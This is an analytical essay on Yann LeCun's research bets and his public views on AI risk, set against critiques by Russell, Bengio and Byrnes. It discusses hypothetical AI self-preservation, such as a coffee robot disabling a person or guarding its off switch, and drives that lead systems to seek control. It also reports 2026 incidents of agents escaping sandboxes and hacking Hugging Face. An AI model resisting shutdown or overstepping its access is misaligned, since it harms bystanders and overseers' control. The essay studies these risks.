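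However, the number of bytes does not measure the amount of information. Most of a video frame repeats the previous one, while a physics textbook condenses centuries of observation. LeCun agrees that video is redundant but argues that the redundancy is useful, because a model can only learn to predict things that have some regularity. That seems right, but it means his argument now depends on the kind of data rather than the amount.

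V-JEPA 2 trained on about 70 times as many hours of video as the child in the example sees, yet it grasped a box only one time in four. Children also move about and handle things, which may matter more than the number of bytes they take in.

LeCun's later work complicates the claim about text. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, measured how closely text models' representations match those of a vision model. They trained a JEPA with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany web images, treating two descriptions of one scene as a pair. It scored 0.184, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. They attribute the gap to next-word prediction, which pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation. But their JEPA was also trained only on text, so text evidently contains more about the visible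 world than the four-year-old example implies. The score doesn't measure reasoning, and their theory doesn't cover world models that predict the effects of actions.

### The forecasts in 2026

One of LeCun's forecasts failed quickly. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

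The argument from compounding errors has done badly too. One unrepaired error should be fatal to a long proof. Yet in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991, and OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checked version, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to planning. It puts a player into small, unfamiliar grid worlds without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

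LeCun's answer is that language models handle discrete symbols well but fail on continuous, noisy data such as video. Proofs and grid puzzles consist of symbols, and he had pointed out to Manyika that a computer can check a proof, which gives the model something to learn from. His answer fits the results, but he concedes a fair amount by giving it, because compounding errors were supposed to ruin any long output, including symbolic output.

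His argument about robots is stronger. In his July talk he noted that there were still no domestic robots, no cars that drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that could do what a house cat does. These shortcomings count against every current approach, including his own.

JEPA planners have improved, mostly in simulation. The LeWAM model of Fu and colleagues reached 93.5 percent of its goals across ten simulated tasks, against 50.9 percent for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA. On four of the tasks, with goals 100 steps away, it reached 46.2 percent, against 10.9 percent for LeWorldModel. LeWAM improved partly because it learns from recorded actions which movements to try, then refines them with its world model. This somewhat resembles the generate-and-select systems that LeCun distinguishes from pure LLMs. JEPA planners still stalled, however, and *Stuck in Place* (2026) explored remedies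 a month later.

The generative approach to world models is also still making progress. *Atlas* (2026), from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, introduced a model that generates up to a minute of video, keeps scenes consistent in three dimensions and improves with more computing power. LeCun can reply that a model that generates convincing video cannot necessarily plan. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) gives him some support, citing a study which found that training on prediction, rather than on reconstructing the input, makes a video model's representations useful for choosing actions.

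### AMI Labs

LeCun took this program to AMI Labs in December 2025. He is executive chairman and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive, so LeCun has left daily management to someone else, as he did at Facebook in 2018. He still lives in New York and teaches at NYU. The AMI Labs website also lists Laurent Solly, Michael Rabbat, Min Lin, Pascale Fung and Saining Xie on the founding team. Rabbat, who runs the work on world models, helped lead V-JEPA 2 at FAIR.

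In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the same valuation Fortune (2025) had reported from the talks in December. Bezos Expeditions, Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital led the round, and Nvidia and Samsung took part. It was the largest seed round a European start-up had raised. In *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, LeCun told Knees and Holtermann (2026) that those involved called it a "coconut" round.

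The intended uses are industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. The first announced partner is Nabla, whose software writes up doctors' consultations. LeBrun also led Nabla, so the partnership is weak evidence of outside demand. LeCun has suggested that Meta might become one of the first customers, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*.

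The company does not expect to sell a product for about five years, and it says little about what the product will be. At a conference in September 2026, Rabbat said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Even a supplier of the field's training data did not know what its data was for. Begeek's *World models* (2026) interprets the silence as a way to keep competitors from copying the plans.

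AMI Labs has promised open publications and open source, and LeCun has kept publishing research. In May, he wrote *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) with Klindt and Balestriero. The October paper on text and vision carries the company's name and comes with code and a demonstration. In *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), Tech Times judged that the spring's papers from his circle supported the JEPA idea but showed that current models remain brittle.

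At the beginning of 2026, LeCun promised "baby" versions of his systems within 12 months. By early December, with a few weeks left, AMI Labs had not presented one. The company's October release is an encoder that matches text with images. It does not predict the effects of actions or make plans.

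## His public views on AI risk

LeCun's doubts about language models also shape what he says about the dangers of AI. He thinks that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that could take control from people, and that engineers who find out how will be able to make it safe. He argued this years before ChatGPT, and his opponents now include Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award.

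### The coffee robot

LeCun made the argument most plainly in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Yet orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals, live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. They also argued that intelligence helps an animal reach its goals but does not supply them. Evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems did not go through evolution, so they have only the goals people set for them. LeCun and Zador expected AI to bring new weapons and job losses, which worried them more than a robot takeover.

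Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered in a comment on LeCun's Facebook post about the article that a machine can have a reason to resist people without any instinct to do so. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives an agent the same reasons to stay switched on and to gain power. Russell imagined a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

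Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the person switches the robot off with probability p before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot to fear death or dislike people.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but that it mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it such a goal with no safeguards. He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. In Russell's example, the safeguard could be a penalty, c, for pressing the button. Pressing it is then worth 1 − c, so the robot does not press it if c is greater than p.

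That penalty fixes the example as Russell wrote it, but a real robot would have other ways to stay on. If it can lock the door before the person reaches the switch, it still gets a reward of 1 and incurs no penalty. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell pointed out that researchers want to prevent that too. Designers would have to foresee every trick or define what is wrong with all of them, which is much harder than adding one penalty.

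LeCun also said that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. This answer works for a task that ends, but not for one like making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another commenter had already raised. He added that a machine built only to stop a rogue AI would always defeat it, given similar computing power. Bengio, who was moderating, thought Russell's worry would also apply to this machine, because its designers might get its goals wrong too.

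LeCun's best point was that engineers can rewrite a machine's objectives directly, while society can only influence people through upbringing and law. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his own case, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both men, because competent engineers chose a bad objective and were able to change it. They disagree about whether engineers would be able to correct such a mistake in a much more capable system. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when everyone's survival was at stake.

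### Objective-driven AI as a safety design

LeCun later gave these safeguards a place in objective-driven AI, the design from his 2022 paper, which LeCun (2023) presented in a set of slides. The system chooses the actions a₁, …, a_T that

minimize C(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_T), subject to gᵢ(ŝₜ) ≤ 0 for every i and t

Here ŝₜ is the predicted state of the world after t actions, C is a cost that measures how badly the task is done, and each gᵢ is a safety constraint. For the coffee robot, C might be the cup's final distance from the person who asked for it, and one constraint might limit how fast the arm moves near people. The planner would reject any plan that broke this limit, no matter how quickly it delivered the coffee.

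An explicit limit has an advantage over fine-tuning a language model because it applies to every plan, and engineers can test whether the planner obeys it. Fine-tuning teaches a model what to avoid through examples and may fail on a request unlike any of them.

The weakness is that the planner checks its constraints against predicted outcomes. If the world model fails to predict that somebody will trip over the robot, the plan passes, however strict the constraint is. Predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they go, as FAIR found with V-JEPA 2, so the constraints would be least reliable for long, ambitious plans.

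Searching for the best plan makes this worse. A planner that compares thousands of plans will tend to find any that score well only because of errors in the model or the cost function. Bengio raised a related problem in 2019. LeCun had suggested that one AI could set another's objectives, rather like the network in a GAN that tells real images from fakes. Bengio replied that such networks are biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output.

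The most detailed criticism came from Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give AI systems safe motivations. The 2022 paper suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity, among others, in the "intrinsic cost", the fixed module that defines the system's basic drives. In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that each of these drives gives the system a reason to seek control. A robot built to avoid a low battery, for example, would have reason to secure its own power supply if it predicted that people might not recharge it. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but the system may need curiosity to learn.

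The paper also suggests making the system feel good when people nearby are happy. Byrnes considered doing this by having people rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, then training a neural network to predict the ratings. He pointed out that such a network might give its highest ratings to footage of people strapped into beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine for keeping the drip running.

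Byrnes admitted he was guessing at the details, because the paper describes these social drives in only a few phrases. He thinks a solution may exist, since most people are kind at least some of the time. But he thinks LeCun should find it before building the rest. That seems a fair criticism, since LeCun presents the design as controllable. Even a sympathetic reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, recommends changes to the architecture.

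The paper is also in tension with what LeCun said in 2019, when he relied on engineers adding new terms to the objective whenever a machine misbehaved. The paper says the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can make the system's behavior drift. He may have meant only that the system and intruders should not be able to alter it, but that its developers could still replace it. But a capable system might have a reason to prevent that replacement, just as the coffee robot has a reason to protect its off switch.

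### Gradual progress and jet engines

LeCun also expects plenty of time to correct mistakes. In September 2023 he told senators that AI might reach human-level intelligence in a decade or two, but that the number could be wrong. That July, Russell had told another Senate committee that his research was about how people can keep power forever over machines that eventually become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Slow progress gives researchers more time to work on that problem but does not solve it.

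LeCun repeated his view in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were warning that AI might become uncontrollable. He called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He said AI improves gradually in many fields, so a machine able to rule humanity cannot suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

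LeCun's comparison of AI with jets is less reassuring than he suggests. He noted in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings. Those accidents killed the people on board, but engineers survived to learn from them and improve later designs. The comparison therefore works only if the early failures of powerful AI are also small enough to learn from. Gradual progress makes that more likely, which is probably the best reason to share some of his optimism.

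In Seoul he also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This seems hard to reconcile with his complaint that fine-tuning never covers the rare questions, since it presumably misses some dangerous ones too.

By then he had been making this case to general audiences for years. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). A week later, on 22 June, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debate in Toronto, arguing against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 percent did not, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

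LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules because they gained votes, though only 3 percent according to Munk Debates (2023) and 4 percent according to Global Nerdy. Nearly two-thirds of the audience still thought AI was an existential threat.

In 2019, Bengio thought it was reasonable to expect a solution, though one wasn't certain. But by May 2026, he was warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity with extinction within ten years, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

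### Open weights as a safety argument

LeCun thinks a few companies controlling AI is a greater danger than AI escaping control. He explained why at a September 2023 hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published as *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He expects AI assistants to one day handle everything people do online and to hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He said people from every culture would have to contribute to such a system, as they do to Wikipedia. He also argued that open models are safer because many more people can find and fix their faults.

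In his written statement to the senators, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun accepted a role for proprietary models and said that the law should neither require openness nor forbid it. He was much angrier a month later. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect their companies from competition.

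At the hearing, Senator Mark Warner said that talk of democratizing access reminded him of social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later and never did. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, agreed with LeCun about basic infrastructure but doubted that openness was the best way to limit harm from specific powerful models. He noted that OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could set rules for how people used it.

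LeCun's description of the Llama releases tends to support Ding. He said that Meta had vetted the people who could download the first model, and that independent testers had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous material. In that answer, he did not mention the leak of the first model's weights, which ended Meta's control over who had them.

Bengio had described both sides of this problem in 2019. He wanted to keep any person, company or AI from gaining too much power, but he also feared that one reckless or greedy person could release a dangerous system. Open weights reduce the danger of concentrated power but make reckless use easier. LeCun told the senators that years of open language models had not caused the harm people predicted. The argument was decent for the models of 2023, but it does not easily apply to the assistants he predicted, which might be smarter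 than their users.

The disagreement became political in California in 2024. A state bill, SB 1047, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their models if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fortune (2024) listed LeCun among the bill's critics that July. Hinton backed the bill in September, along with more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. The next day, according to VentureBeat, LeCun wrote that many supporters had a "distorted view" of AI because of inexperience, naïveté and exaggerated faith in their employers' lead.

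That may have been true of some of the employees, but hardly of Hinton, who had decades of experience and had left Google the year before to speak more freely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

### The agents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes, which are closed environments for running software safely, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was one of several such incidents that year. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

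LeCun is probably right about the immediate cause. The interview also mentions an OpenAI safety researcher who had blamed poor security that week but thought it could lead to "great harm to the world". Nothing LeCun described requires the agents to have wanted power, which fits what he and Zador wrote in 2019.

It fits Russell's argument at least as well. Russell claimed that a machine given a task would do harmful things if they helped, and never that machines would want power for its own sake. An agent that breaks into another company's systems while doing what people asked comes close to doing this. Hinton had made the same argument a few days before the interview. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI's main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it, and that it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of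 people".

LeCun's explanation also weakens one of his older arguments. In 2019 he said that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a way of correcting bad behavior. He now says that leading laboratories cannot build a secure sandbox. If so, the world cannot rely on the people building the most capable systems to include such safeguards. The incidents show that careless design is a more serious risk than he used to allow, though they do not show that AI will permanently escape control.

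Much of the interview was about people. LeCun called effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk, "super toxic", and Amodei "completely deluded". The Decoder had reported that, when LeCun was still at Meta, he called Amodei deluded about the dangers of current AI. In the interview, LeCun also said that warnings of extinction frighten the public. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) had quoted him in May as saying that some high school students were depressed because they believed such warnings. That is a good reason to be careful about making them, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

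### His interests and his influence at Meta

LeCun has had a commercial interest in this argument throughout. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away at little cost while rivals needed to charge for their models, and SB 1047 could have made it liable for harm caused by models it had released. AMI Labs now needs investors to believe that language models are a dead end and that his alternative is controllable. Amodei, whom he attacks most often, also has a commercial interest, because his company sells language models. But LeCun held the central view in 2019, well before Llama, and kept it after leaving Meta, so Meta's interests probably don't fully explain it.

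There is little evidence that he shaped Meta's policy on AI risk. He had argued for opening Llama 2, but he said the decision was Zuckerberg's. In his written testimony, he said that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies", but also that he advised the company on AI strategy. When senators asked him about legislation, he several times offered to put them in touch with colleagues. Meta's letter against SB 1047 came from Rob Sherman, a policy executive, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

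He told the senators that he was arguing for open AI "personally" and that openness was also Meta's policy. Meta has kept its best models closed since he left. His absence may have made that easier, but the cost of building those models would be a sufficient reason by itself.
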